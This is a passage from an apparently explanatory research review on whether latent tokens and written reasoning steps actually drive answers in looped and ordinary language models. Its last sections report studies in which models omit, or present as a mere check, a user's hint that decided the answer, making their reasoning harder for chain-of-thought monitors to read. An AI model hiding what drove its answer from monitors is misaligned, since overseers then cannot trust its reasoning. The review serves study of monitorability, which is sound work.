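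Over ten epochs (passes through the training data) in the middle of training, Coconut's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Most of the drop in responsiveness came in a single epoch, when the number of latent tokens went from two to three.

| Epoch | Latent tokens | Accuracy on original questions | Right, then followed the edit | Right, then kept the old answer |
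|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 79.5% | 220 | 41 |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7% | 128 | 157 |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6% | 104 | 240 |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5% | 65 | 326 |

Two more training runs with different random seeds showed the same fall, and so did Coconut built on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, where responsiveness dropped by 42.3 points over the same two stages. CODI was unresponsive from the start. On GPT-2, its score was zero after the first epoch and still below 0.01 after 18. The finished models both had low scores, so this difference could only be seen by measuring responsiveness during training.

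Much of the responsiveness Coconut lost probably came from the steps it had still been writing out as text. With two latent tokens, the model writes out every step after the second, and 335 of the 405 edits change the last link. With three, the shortest problems no longer have any written steps, and responsiveness fell most on those problems.

A swapping experiment supports this reading. Jin and colleagues exchanged latent tokens between the original and edited versions of each question, in both directions and at three points in training, and only two of 2,430 answers changed. This held even at epoch 15, when the model changed its answers to match most edits, so the latent tokens did not determine which answer it gave. The model could still read the edited rule in the question and write out the remaining steps.

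### What raised responsiveness

To test whether the change in stage caused the loss, Jin and colleagues trained a copy of the model with two latent tokens for six more epochs. Its responsiveness stayed between 0.64 and 0.69, then dropped from 0.65 to 0.44 in the first epoch with three latent tokens. The loss therefore follows the removal of a written step rather than the amount of training.

They then tried two remedies. The first adds a loss that gives each latent token a target. For example, when a latent token replaces "Every bompus is a wumpus", the loss trains the hidden state at that point to predict the first token of "wumpus". This is similar to the step loss that made LOTUS's latent tokens readable. The second remedy, replay, mixes in examples from earlier stages for 30% of training, so that the model still trains on some steps written as text.

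The table shows the results at the end of a shortened curriculum. In the columns marked "partly written", the model used only two latent tokens and wrote out the later steps.

| Training | Responsiveness, all latent | Accuracy, all latent | Responsiveness, partly written | Accuracy, partly written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Coconut | 0.101 | 89.6% | 0.101 | 89.5% |
| Targets for latent tokens | 0.296 | 95.6% | 0.274 | 84.6% |
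| Replay | 0.093 | 91.7% | 0.532 | 83.6% |
| Both | 0.282 | 95.8% | 0.555 | 88.0% |

When all the reasoning was latent, training the latent tokens on the intermediate steps nearly tripled the model's responsiveness to edits without lowering its accuracy. The model still failed to follow about seven edits in ten, so a developer who trains latent tokens to represent the right steps can't assume that the answer will depend on those steps.

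When the model wrote some of its reasoning, replay preserved its ability to follow an edit through the text. Replay did not help with latent reasoning. No version reached the 0.725 scored by the model that wrote out every step, but that model was also the least accurate, at 75.6%.

Responsiveness measures behaviour, so a high score wouldn't prove that the model reasoned in its latent tokens. It could follow the edit through a shortcut or through computation elsewhere in its layers. Jin and colleagues also tested these remedies on only one task and one small model.

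### Where latent tokens have strong effects

Latent tokens influence the answer much more in studies of tasks with strictly ordered steps. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model on the same polynomial task as MR-Loop, with a modulus of 50. With inputs 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate value is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, and the answer is 39, the remainder when 22 × 4 + 1 = 89 is divided by 50.

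Liang and Pan changed the second input so that the model answered incorrectly, then copied in hidden states from the correct run. Copying the state at the marker that opens latent reasoning restored up to 100% of the answers. Copying the first latent token's state restored about 80%, and copying the second's restored about 70% in the earlier layers. Copying the later tokens' states restored none, although the logit lens could read the intermediate value at all six latent tokens. So in this model, early latent tokens carry a value that decides the answer, while later ones hold a readable copy that can't restore the answer alone.

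The latent tokens also carried only part of the computation. When Liang and Pan changed the last input instead, copying latent tokens restored no answers, while copying the state at the answer position could restore all of them. The model takes the last input directly from the question and combines it with the intermediate value at the end. Every intermediate value was readable in problems with two or three steps, but usually only the last one or two were readable in longer problems. A modulus of 50 allows the shortcuts that MR-Loop seemed to use. With prime moduli, which rule out those shortcuts, CODI's accuracy dropped and its intermediate values were no longer readable.

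Cywiński and colleagues, cited by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, found similar evidence for word problems. In three-step problems, a CODI model stored the results of the first two steps in its third and fifth latent tokens. Activation patching confirmed that the model needed these stored results.

Aswal and colleagues ran a broader version of this test. They replaced a question with one that had a different answer, then restored the original run's states at selected positions. For Coconut and CODI on GSM8K, restoring all the latent tokens recovered the original output better than restoring any other set of positions. On ProsQA, restoring the latent tokens did almost nothing to recover the original output.

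They conclude that latent tokens influence answers to varying degrees, rather than being simply used or unused. As further evidence, they found the directions in each latent token to which the model's loss was most sensitive. Removing those directions lowered accuracy on GSM8K but not on ProsQA. Amplifying them by up to 100 times did change ProsQA answers, and in Coconut and the fixed-token model it did so more often than amplifying random directions. Latent tokens amplified that much are very unlike ordinary ones, so this result shows only that the tokens could change ProsQA answers. The removal result suggests that they normally don't.

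Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, make the stronger claim that early latent tokens are "causal hubs", but their own figures are modest. Removing every latent token changed 10.7% of answers. Keeping only the first token reduced this to 8.7%, so it accounts for about a fifth of the effect. Small edits to an early token changed 21.5% or 24.1% of answers, depending on the method. However, the researchers chose the direction of each edit to push the model towards a particular answer. These higher rates therefore show that the tokens can steer the model, but don't measure how much it relies on them in ordinary use.

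Transplanting a whole set of latent tokens from another question changed only 2.5% of answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95.0%. Chang and colleagues still interpret the latent transplants as transferring reasoning plans, because 48.3% of them moved the model towards the other question's answer. If this figure counts any rise in that answer's probability, about 50% would be expected by chance.

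### Task, answer format and replacement

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. On ProsQA, a model can usually pick the right category without following the links, so it hardly needs its latent tokens. On the polynomial task and GSM8K, the answer normally depends on values that the question doesn't state. Jin and colleagues also used GSM8K to separate the effect of the task from that of the answer format. They trained two Coconut models on the same problems, one to give the number and the other to choose between two options. They then replaced all the latent tokens with noise of the same length, or with those from another question, and counted how many answers changed.

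| Task | Noise, first checkpoint | Noise, last checkpoint | Another question's tokens, first | Another question's tokens, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA, two options | 13.9% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GSM8K, two options | 31.6% | 10.1% | 33.3% | 11.3% |
| GSM8K, open answer | 64.1% | 87.4% | 88.7% | 93.2% |

Over training, the model that chose between two options came to depend less on its latent tokens, while the model that gave open answers came to depend more on them. Their levels of dependence aren't directly comparable. Even if latent tokens completely determined a choice between two equally common options, swapping in random ones would change only about half the answers, whereas almost any disturbance can change an open number. That limit can't explain the opposite trends. The model with two options may learn to recognise which number looks right, which takes less calculation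 than producing it. The two models also started from different checkpoints, so Jin and colleagues are cautious about attributing the difference to the format alone.

Coconut's accuracy did not indicate how much its latent tokens mattered. On questions with two options, it scored 86.8%, compared with 82.8% for written reasoning, even though its latent tokens were losing influence. On questions with open answers, its latent tokens mattered a great deal, but it scored 35.6%, compared with 44.6% for written reasoning.

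The choice of replacement can change how much a model appears to depend on its latent tokens. In CODI built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing the latent tokens with zeros changed 36.9% of ProsQA answers at the end of training. Replacing them with noise changed 1.4%, and using the average token for each position changed 0.4%. An average over many questions contains almost no information about the current one, so the model apparently needs an ordinary-looking vector in each position but not content specific to the question. A researcher who used only zeros would have concluded that CODI depends heavily on its latent reasoning. Li and colleagues used zeros throughout, so the answer changes they measured may also overstate this dependence.

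Replacing latent tokens with zeros can also seem to improve a model. In the two-option version of GSM8K, this corrected 18.0% of Coconut's wrong answers, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that latent tokens sometimes interfere with the right answer. But with two options, a wrong answer that switches to the other option becomes right, so some corrections would occur even if the zeros only disturbed answers the model was unsure of.

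Swapping in latent tokens from another question changed 93.2% of open GSM8K answers, but Jin and colleagues counted any change. They didn't test whether the model combined the other question's intermediate values with the numbers in its own question, in the way that MR-Loop continued from a transplanted entity. The result therefore shows that the answer depends on the latent tokens, but doesn't establish that they work as steps.

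The strength of the model probably matters as well. The swaps changed 93.2% of answers in GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, while the transplants changed 2.5% in a study of models with 3 to 8 billion. Larger models can solve more of an easy problem while they read it, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that stronger base models are less sensitive to a zeroed token. If this explains the difference, swaps should also have large effects in bigger models on problems too hard for them to answer directly.

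## Deleting and changing written reasoning steps

Some looped models also write out their reasoning. The Thinking versions of Ouro can write thousands of tokens before they answer a logic puzzle, and a researcher can delete or change any sentence of that text. Researchers developed such tests on ordinary language models, and no published study appears to have run them on a looped one. The closest is *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026), which adds a cue to the question and checks whether Ouro's reasoning mentions it, but doesn't edit the reasoning.

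Zhu and colleagues claim that looped models' reasoning traces agree better with the final output than written reasoning does. But they compared Ouro's loop states with an ordinary model, so their evidence doesn't cover the text that Ouro's Thinking versions write. For that text, the best guide is what the tests have found in ordinary models, along with where extra loops might distort those tests.

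### Hidden cues, cuts and mistakes

In 2023, Miles Turpin and co-authors found that written reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. Their prompts included worked examples that favoured a particular answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's answers followed this bias, but its reasoning gave a different explanation and never mentioned the biased examples.

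A hidden cue can show that something is missing from the text. It can't show whether the model used the steps it did write. Lanham and colleagues therefore changed the steps themselves. They used a dialogue model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tests, and sampled 100 chains of thought per question, with an average length of four sentences. They made four kinds of change:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
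- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest again.
- They reworded the opening sentences and let the model continue.
- They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, known as filler.

The effect of cutting the reasoning varied widely between tests. The full reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science. How much the model depended on the reasoning was also a poor guide to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On the logic test LogiQA, the reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the model's answers depended on the reasoning more there than on any other test except AQuA.

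Rewording hardly affected accuracy, so the model probably wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. Filler didn't raise accuracy, which suggests that extra time to compute didn't help the model by itself. That result may not carry over to looped models, because they are trained to use extra passes that produce no text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a shorter version of the filler test, which replaces the chain with a single "..." and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. It applies this test to chains that failed a test for mentioning a hint, so the same chain can fail one test of faithfulness and pass another.

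When researchers insert a mistake into the reasoning, a changed answer can be hard to interpret. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say the model picked the closest option, but 7.2% is closer to 6%. The edit affected the answer, but the new answer doesn't follow from the edited step.

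Larger models generally depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion did. On addition problems, models also depended less on their reasoning when the sums were easier. This is probably because a model needs the written reasoning less when it can answer without it. Lanham and colleagues caution that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers, so each test can only help rule out one way for reasoning to be unfaithful.

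### Separating the question from the reasoning

A model that writes its reasoning can draw on both the question and the text when it answers. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) measured the two influences separately with causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a change into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, here the written reasoning, and the part that doesn't.

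In one of their examples, the original question asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered question replaces Vulcan with Neptune. Each question comes with its own reasoning, which the researchers can exchange:

indirect effect = accuracy with the original question and reasoning − accuracy with the original question and the other reasoning

direct effect = accuracy with the original question and reasoning − accuracy with the other question and the original reasoning

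A large indirect effect means that the model follows the reasoning, and a large direct effect means that it follows the question. Suppose the question is 3 × 4 + 5 but the reasoning is "2 × 4 = 8, 8 + 5 = 13". A model that follows the reasoning answers 13, and one that follows the question answers 17.

| Test | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
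| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

Paul and colleagues report that the indirect effect gets weaker in more capable models on certain tasks. The GSM8K results fit this pattern, but on the other two tests the effect was larger in GPT-4 than in ChatGPT. They also found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when they gave it altered reasoning. This isn't necessarily a fault, because if the question is about Vulcan and the altered reasoning is about Neptune, it makes sense for the model to go back to the question.

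### A score for each step

Counting changed answers misses cases where the model keeps its answer but becomes less sure of it. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, instead score each step by how much the original answer loses in log-probability when they change that step:

score = ln p(answer | original reasoning) − ln p(answer | reasoning with the step changed)

Both probabilities also depend on the question. A score of s means the change made the original answer e^s times less likely. The replacement is an irrelevant fact from a similar domain, which the model rewrites to match the style of the original step.

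Suppose a model writes "3 × 4 = 12. 12 + 5 = 17." and gives 17 a probability of 0.96. The experimenter then replaces the first step with "9 − 2 = 7". The score depends on what happens to the rest of the text, as these invented figures show.

| Rest of the reasoning | Probability of 17 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes it again | 0.24 | ln(0.96 / 0.24) = 1.39 |
| It stays as "12 + 5 = 17" | 0.94 | ln(0.96 / 0.94) = 0.02 |
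| The experimenter deletes both steps instead | 0.12 | ln(0.96 / 0.12) = 2.08 |

When the later step stays in place, the model can read the 17 there, so the first step seems not to matter even if the model needed it to write the second. Deleting everything measures the value of both steps together. The choice makes a large difference. For the ordinary model Qwen3-8B, the average scores for the three versions were 0.58, 0.43 and 3.47 on GSM8K, but only 0.09, 0.07 and 0.15 on StrategyQA.

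Swaroop and colleagues found that a score below 0.5 typically means the model ignored the changed step or corrected it. A score above 8 means the original answer has become more than about 3,000 times less likely. At that level the new text is typically incoherent, so a very high score more often indicates damage than strong dependence.

They also trained models on chains in which a changed step had disrupted the reasoning. This raised Qwen3-8B's first score on GSM8K from 0.58 to 1.33, while accuracy fell from 90% to 87%. When they left out the part of the training that rewards right answers, the score reached 3.14 but accuracy fell to 39%. A model that carries an irrelevant fact through to its answer scores higher than one that corrects it, so some of the gain may come from the model checking its steps less. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the score for deleted steps,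 which involves no false facts, also rose, from 3.47 to 4.66.

### Replacing the state behind a written step

A stricter test is to specify in advance which answer the change should produce. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (September 2026), Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane leave the text alone and replace the hidden states at the words that state a step. They used lookup questions of two to six hops about made-up names, so the models couldn't recall any answers from training.

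Suppose a prompt states that Mip leads to Tov, Tov leads to Rel, and Sul leads to Nax. The model writes "Step 1: Tov", then "Step 2: Rel", and answers Rel. A second prompt is the same except that Mip leads to Sul, so the model writes "Sul" as its first step. The experimenter replaces the hidden states at "Tov" in the first run with those at "Sul" in the second. The text still reads "Tov", but if the model relies on the states at that step, it should now answer Nax.

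The results for Qwen3-4B, with the replacement at layer 8 of 36, were as follows.

| Change | Runs that gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| States at the written step | 76.9% |
| The same states at a random position | 11.3% |
| States at the matching fact in the prompt | 83% |
| States replaced after the answer | 0% |
| Text of the written step | 88.2% |

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the 83% as the most that such a replacement could achieve. The written steps reached about 93% of that maximum (the paper gives 96%, which doesn't match its rates). In another control, they inserted a name that came from an unrelated question and didn't appear in the facts, and the model answered with that name in only 1–15% of cases. So in this task, most written steps carry the value that the model uses next. This agrees with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion that models work out intermediate results as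 they write them.

On the same questions and steps, editing the text produced the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than replacing the states. In 111 cases only the text edit produced it, and in 14 only the replacement did. The gap was 20.2 points for two-hop questions and 6.6 for six-hop ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the steps, especially on easy questions.

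Some of that gap may arise because the replacement misses part of the step. The replacement starts at layer 8, so information about "Tov" can still reach later tokens from the layers below, whereas a text edit changes every layer. Names of different lengths also don't line up exactly, which cuts off part of some replacements. 83% can't be a true maximum if text editing reaches 88.2%. It seems safer to treat the two rates as a range for how often the model depends on a step.

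The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps. At its best middle layer, the replacement worked in 54.8% of cases, with the success rate falling from 68.4% for two hops to 29.7% for six. Text edits worked in 67.6% of cases, so an experimenter who edited only the text would have missed much of this weaker dependence.

To run this test on Ouro, an experimenter would have to choose a loop as well as a layer. In Qwen3-4B, replacing the states had no effect from layer 20 onwards, presumably because lower layers had already passed the relevant information to later tokens. In a looped model, those lower layers run again in the next loop, so a replacement made too late to have an effect in one loop might still have one in the next. This is an inference from the architecture, and no one seems to have tested it.

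### Where in the chain the dependence lies

Dependence may also vary along a chain. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time, deleted everything after it and measured how far the model's confidence fell. Their measure uses the margin between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one:

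loss = 100 × (margin with the original chain − margin with the corrupted chain) / size of the original margin

If the margin falls from 8 to 2, the loss is 75. If it rises from 8 to 12, the loss is −50, meaning the corruption made the model more confident.

They tested three ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic, logic and matching brackets. They report that the loss peaked at 70–85% of the chain's length and then dropped, and suggest that developers could cut the steps after the peak. But by the step counts they list, only three of the nine peaks fall in that range. In the 16-step logic problems, the peak came at the last step for two of the three models, so there were no later steps to cut.

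The design also makes some decline likely, because when the experimenters corrupt a late step, the intact steps before it may be enough to reach the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small loss could mean either that the model doesn't rely on the corrupted step or that the earlier steps were already sufficient.

Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters answered 99% of the logic problems correctly, but its average loss was −52.5, so corrupting its reasoning made it more confident of the right answer on average. The average loss on the same problems was 84.3 for a DeepSeek model and 20.6 for a Llama model. Ye and colleagues call reasoning like Gemma's a rationalisation after the fact. The text still affected Gemma, since changing it moved the margin by about half.

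A late peak can also occur because the text states the answer near the end. Solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of these solutions and asked Qwen2.5-3B for the answer. Accuracy fell by 76 points. With only the answer line removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 96% to 92%. In another set of problems, where the early steps define the key quantities and no line states the answer, corrupting the first third lowered accuracy by 77 points.

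Garcia also gave models correct steps followed by a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63–100% of cases, compared with 30% for a model with 14 billion and about 1% for one with 32 billion. Yet when he followed models as they wrote their own reasoning, fewer than 5% of answers were settled early. A model may therefore need its steps while writing them, but not use them when a finished chain already contains an answer it can copy.

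### Answers that are readable early

The models in Garcia's study rarely settled on an answer early, but larger reasoning models sometimes do. In *Reasoning Theater* (March 2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the final answer by applying a probe to the hidden states so far, making the model answer immediately, and asking another language model whether the text pointed to an answer yet.

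On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before the reader of the text could tell the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all the methods started with low accuracy and improved together.

To measure this, they calculated the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose. Suppose the probe goes from 85% to 95% over a chain while the reader goes from 35% to 95%. The rates are 0.10 and 0.60, so the difference is 0.50. A difference near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the hidden states do.

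| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear in DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker in GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. One of these responses went through all four options three times without changing the probe's confidence.

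Some of the gap may exist because the reader could decline to name an answer, while the probe always had to choose one. Even after the probe is confident, the rest of the text can still change the answer. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was correct for version 2. The text that followed identified the question as being about version 3, and the model changed its answer.

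Stopping the model early is a more direct test. The researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU questions as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. Most of the later text was therefore unnecessary for getting those questions right, although some of the lost 3% may be questions like the one about Python.

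### Steps that the model can recompute

A deleted step can look unused because the model can recompute it from the question, just as Huginn can recompute a value erased from its state. This supports the view of Zhao, Sun and colleagues that it is naive to judge a step's faithfulness solely by perturbing it.

One of Swaroop and colleagues' examples may be a case of this. It asks whether it would be unusual to play an energetic kind of dance music at a funeral. Qwen3-4B wrote four steps, and changing any of them left its confidence in the answer the same. Swaroop and colleagues take this to mean that the model had fixed its answer before writing the steps. But the question states that funerals are sombre and that raves aren't, so the model could have recovered each original step from the question.

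Garcia proposes testing the model on the question alone. If it does nearly as well as it does with the reasoning, an unchanged answer after a deletion reveals little about whether the model used the text. This check can't show what happened in the original run, but it identifies the questions on which a deletion test is worth running.

More loops would probably make this problem worse, though this is an inference, not a measured result. Saunshi and colleagues proved that loops can in principle stand in for written steps, and the smaller Ouro solves more GSM8K problems without written reasoning after four loops than after one. With more loops, it could therefore make up for a deleted step on more of the problems. A researcher who deleted steps at each loop count might then see the answers depend less on the written steps and conclude that the reasoning had become less faithful, when the model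 had only become better at making up for missing steps.

This should hold only up to the number of loops used in training. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* cites earlier work in which running a model for more loops than it was trained with made its answers worse, a failure known as overthinking. Running Ouro for eight loops instead of four might therefore weaken its ability to recompute a step.

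### Edits that disturb the answer

Damaged text can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to the step. The model may stop following the format, or its answer may be affected by a contradiction it would never have written. A test that treats every changed answer as evidence of dependence on the step will then overstate that dependence. Such a test would count the television problem, where a calculated 6% led to the answer 4.67%, as a full case of dependence.

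Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane reduce this error by counting a replacement only if the model then gives the answer that the replacement predicts. Up to 19% of their replacements at a written step changed the answer to something else, and a looser test would have counted those too. Rewording a step without changing its meaning is another useful control, since a model that uses only the step's content should keep its answer.

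The effect of loops on this error is harder to predict, and what follows is again inference. Extra loops might reduce the disturbance by letting the model detect that a changed step conflicts with the question and ignore it. But they could also make the disturbance grow, as they can with an altered hidden state. In a re-read loop such as Huginn's, the changed words enter the state again in every loop, so their effect is less likely to fade. The question also enters again each time, which should help the model recover.

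An experiment on Ouro-Thinking could separate these possibilities. The researcher would have the model write its reasoning with four loops, then use that same text throughout, because the model would write different text with a different number of loops. For 3 × 4 + 5, the researcher would change the written 12 to 20, delete everything after it, and ask for the answer with two, three and four loops. An answer of 25 would mean that the model had used the changed step, while 17 would mean that it had ignored the step or recomputed it. Any other answer would suggest that the edit had disturbed the model's reasoning. If the problems were ones the model can't solve from the question alone at any of these loop counts, recomputation would be an unlikely explanation for the original answer.

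## Whether more loops make written reasoning less informative

Deleting or changing a written step shows whether the answer depends on that step. People who monitor a model for bad behaviour usually only need to tell from the text what decided the answer, for example whether the model relied on a hint that it shouldn't have used. Monitorability is how well they can do this.

A text can be easy to monitor and still leave out most of the computation. Suppose a user asks for 3 × 4 + 5 and adds, "I think it's 17." If the model writes "The user thinks it's 17, and that looks right", an observer can see that the guess influenced the answer, but can't see any multiplication the model did in its loops. Another model might take 17 from the user and then write "3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17" to justify it. Those steps are correct, but an observer couldn't tell from them that the user's guess decided the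 answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a model planning something difficult and harmful would probably have to write some of the plan down, because an ordinary transformer's opaque serial depth is limited. Loops raise that limit, so Wang and colleagues tested whether extra loops make Ouro's written reasoning less informative.

### A score for monitorability

The experiment tested both sizes of Ouro-Thinking at four, six and eight loops on eight tasks, with four runs per question. Each question had one version with a cue and one without. In five tasks (Logic, Science, Engineering, Health and Safety), the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three (Knowledge, Preference and Law Judgment), it was a condition the answer should take into account. For example, one Preference question offers four ways to start the day, and its cue is that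 the user feels steadier when mornings run on autopilot.

The monitor, another language model called Qwen3.8-27B, read the reasoning and flagged a response if the text mentioned the cue and relied on it to reach the answer. On Logic, the monitor and two other judges all agreed on more than 90% of responses.

The share of flagged responses isn't a fair score by itself, because the model would have got some questions right without the cue. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the smallest share of successes that the cue must have caused:

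R = [P(success | cue) − P(success | no cue)] / P(success | cue)

They then compare the monitor's flags with that share:

score = min(P(flagged | cue, success) / R, 1)

For example, if the cue raises success from 40% to 80%, R is (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.80 = 0.5, so at least half of the successes are due to the cue. A monitor that flags 30% of the successes scores 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.6, and one that flags 50% or more scores 1.

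The score counts only questions on which the cue helped. To compare loop counts, it uses only questions on which the cue helped at all three loop counts, so every score comes from the same questions. But with only four runs per question, success rates move in steps of 25 percentage points, so a cue can easily seem to help by chance.

The score also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every response would get the maximum. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* uses a stricter measure, the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. The same monitor would score zero on this measure because its true negative rate is zero. The two scores therefore can't be compared directly.

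### Four, six and eight loops

Extra loops made little difference on average under ordinary prompts. The table shows the percentage scores of a monitor that reads only the reasoning.

| Task | Smaller Ouro, 4 loops | Smaller Ouro, 8 loops | Larger Ouro, 4 loops | Larger Ouro, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.3 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 71.0 |
| Science | 49.5 | 32.8 | 66.2 | 50.0 |
| Engineering | 70.5 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
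| Health | 36.1 | 58.8 | 55.5 | 61.9 |
| Safety | 38.0 | 30.7 | 28.5 | 38.5 |
| Knowledge | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Preference | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Law Judgment | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Average | 71.0 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 71.9 |

Although the averages are flat, Science fell by about 16 points in both models, and Health rose in both, by 23 points in the smaller one. The samples seem small. The smaller model's Science scores equal 53/107 and 40/122, which suggests that each is based on little more than a hundred successful responses, many to the same questions. One drop of this size among 16 comparisons would be weak evidence, but the evidence is somewhat stronger because the drop occurred in both models.

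The last three tasks score close to the maximum at every loop count, which raises the averages. A model can hardly weigh four morning routines against the user's preference without mentioning the preference, so these tasks are a poor test of whether extra loops make a model leave a cue out of its written reasoning.

Extra loops affected the smaller model's final answers more clearly than its reasoning. When the monitor saw only the answer, the smaller model's average score fell from 33.0% with four loops to 16.9% with eight, and its score on Preference fell from 46.2% to 2.6%. The larger model's average hardly changed. On the question about morning routines, the smaller model with four loops gave a 156-token answer that explained how the preference favoured its choice. With eight loops it gave only the letter, although its reasoning still discussed the preference.

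When Wang and colleagues asked the models to leave the deciding factor out of their reasoning, scores on Logic, Science and Engineering fell with more loops. On Logic, the smaller model's score fell from 77.9% with four loops to 41.8% with eight. Scores on the other five tasks did not clearly fall.

### Accuracy, length and the use of the cue

These drops do not seem to come from the extra loops damaging the models or shortening their reasoning. In the runs behind the Logic figures, the smaller model's average success rate over all eight tasks was 66.7% with four loops and 67.2% with eight, and its average response grew from 3,745 to 4,177 tokens. Both averages barely changed for the larger model.

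Across 32 combinations of model, task and prompt, Wang and colleagues also found that the change in monitorability had a rank correlation of −0.13 with the change in success rate and 0.25 with the change in length. Neither was statistically significant, but with 32 combinations a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so the comparison could have missed a modest link. In the larger model, Logic responses did get shorter, from 9,019 to 7,561 tokens, as the score fell from 73.6% to 57.9%. Length can't explain the larger drop in the smaller model, whose Logic responses grew slightly.

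A reading of the responses suggested that with four loops, the models more often worked openly from the user's guess, while with more loops they tended to present it as a check on their own reasoning or not mention it. In one Logic puzzle about matching students to book chapters, the final answer was the same at all three loop counts, but the reasoning referred to the guess 22 times with four loops, six times with six and never with eight.

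The extra loops probably don't let the model solve most of the puzzles itself, which would make it honest to leave out the guess. The smaller model solved more than half of the Logic puzzles under ordinary prompts when it had the guess, but only 8.5% with four loops and 13.0% with eight when it didn't. It must still have relied on the guess for most of its successes, so reasoning that treats the guess as a mere check is misleading. Wang and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism, and they chose their examples to illustrate the pattern, not to measure how common it is.

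### What the loop counts can't separate

Ouro was trained with four loops, so a drop at eight loops could come from the extra computation or from running the model beyond its training range. The stable success rates make general damage unlikely, but a model can write differently without losing accuracy. Comparing two loops with four would have stayed within the training range, but Wang and colleagues left out two loops because the models repeated themselves too much on the harder tasks.

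The experiment also changes the number of loops after the model has learned how to write its reasoning. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of extra computation, but it misses the effect of training with more loops, which may be more important. A model trained with eight loops throughout might learn to write less because it needs less text. Ouro learned to write its reasoning with four loops, and may keep writing the same way even if extra loops let it do more of the reasoning without text.

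Wang and colleagues note that others have begun to study looped models through later stages of training. Among them, Nick Kuhn and co-authors reported in September 2026 that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

Ouro was also the only open model family the researchers found that reasons well and lets them vary the number of loops. Huginn rarely made meaningful use of the cue on GSM8K, so a monitor had little to detect. Both Ouro models are small, and larger looped models may behave differently.

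### Looped against non-looped models

To look beyond Ouro, Wang and colleagues tested Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model that runs 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. They compared it with six ordinary models of similar size, similar layer count or similar effective depth. These are the average scores under ordinary prompts:

| Model | Matched on | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (looped) | – | 81.4% |
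| Qwen3.5-4B | Parameters | 70.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Parameters | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Stored layers | 66.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Stored layers | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Effective depth | 73.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Effective depth | 76.9% |

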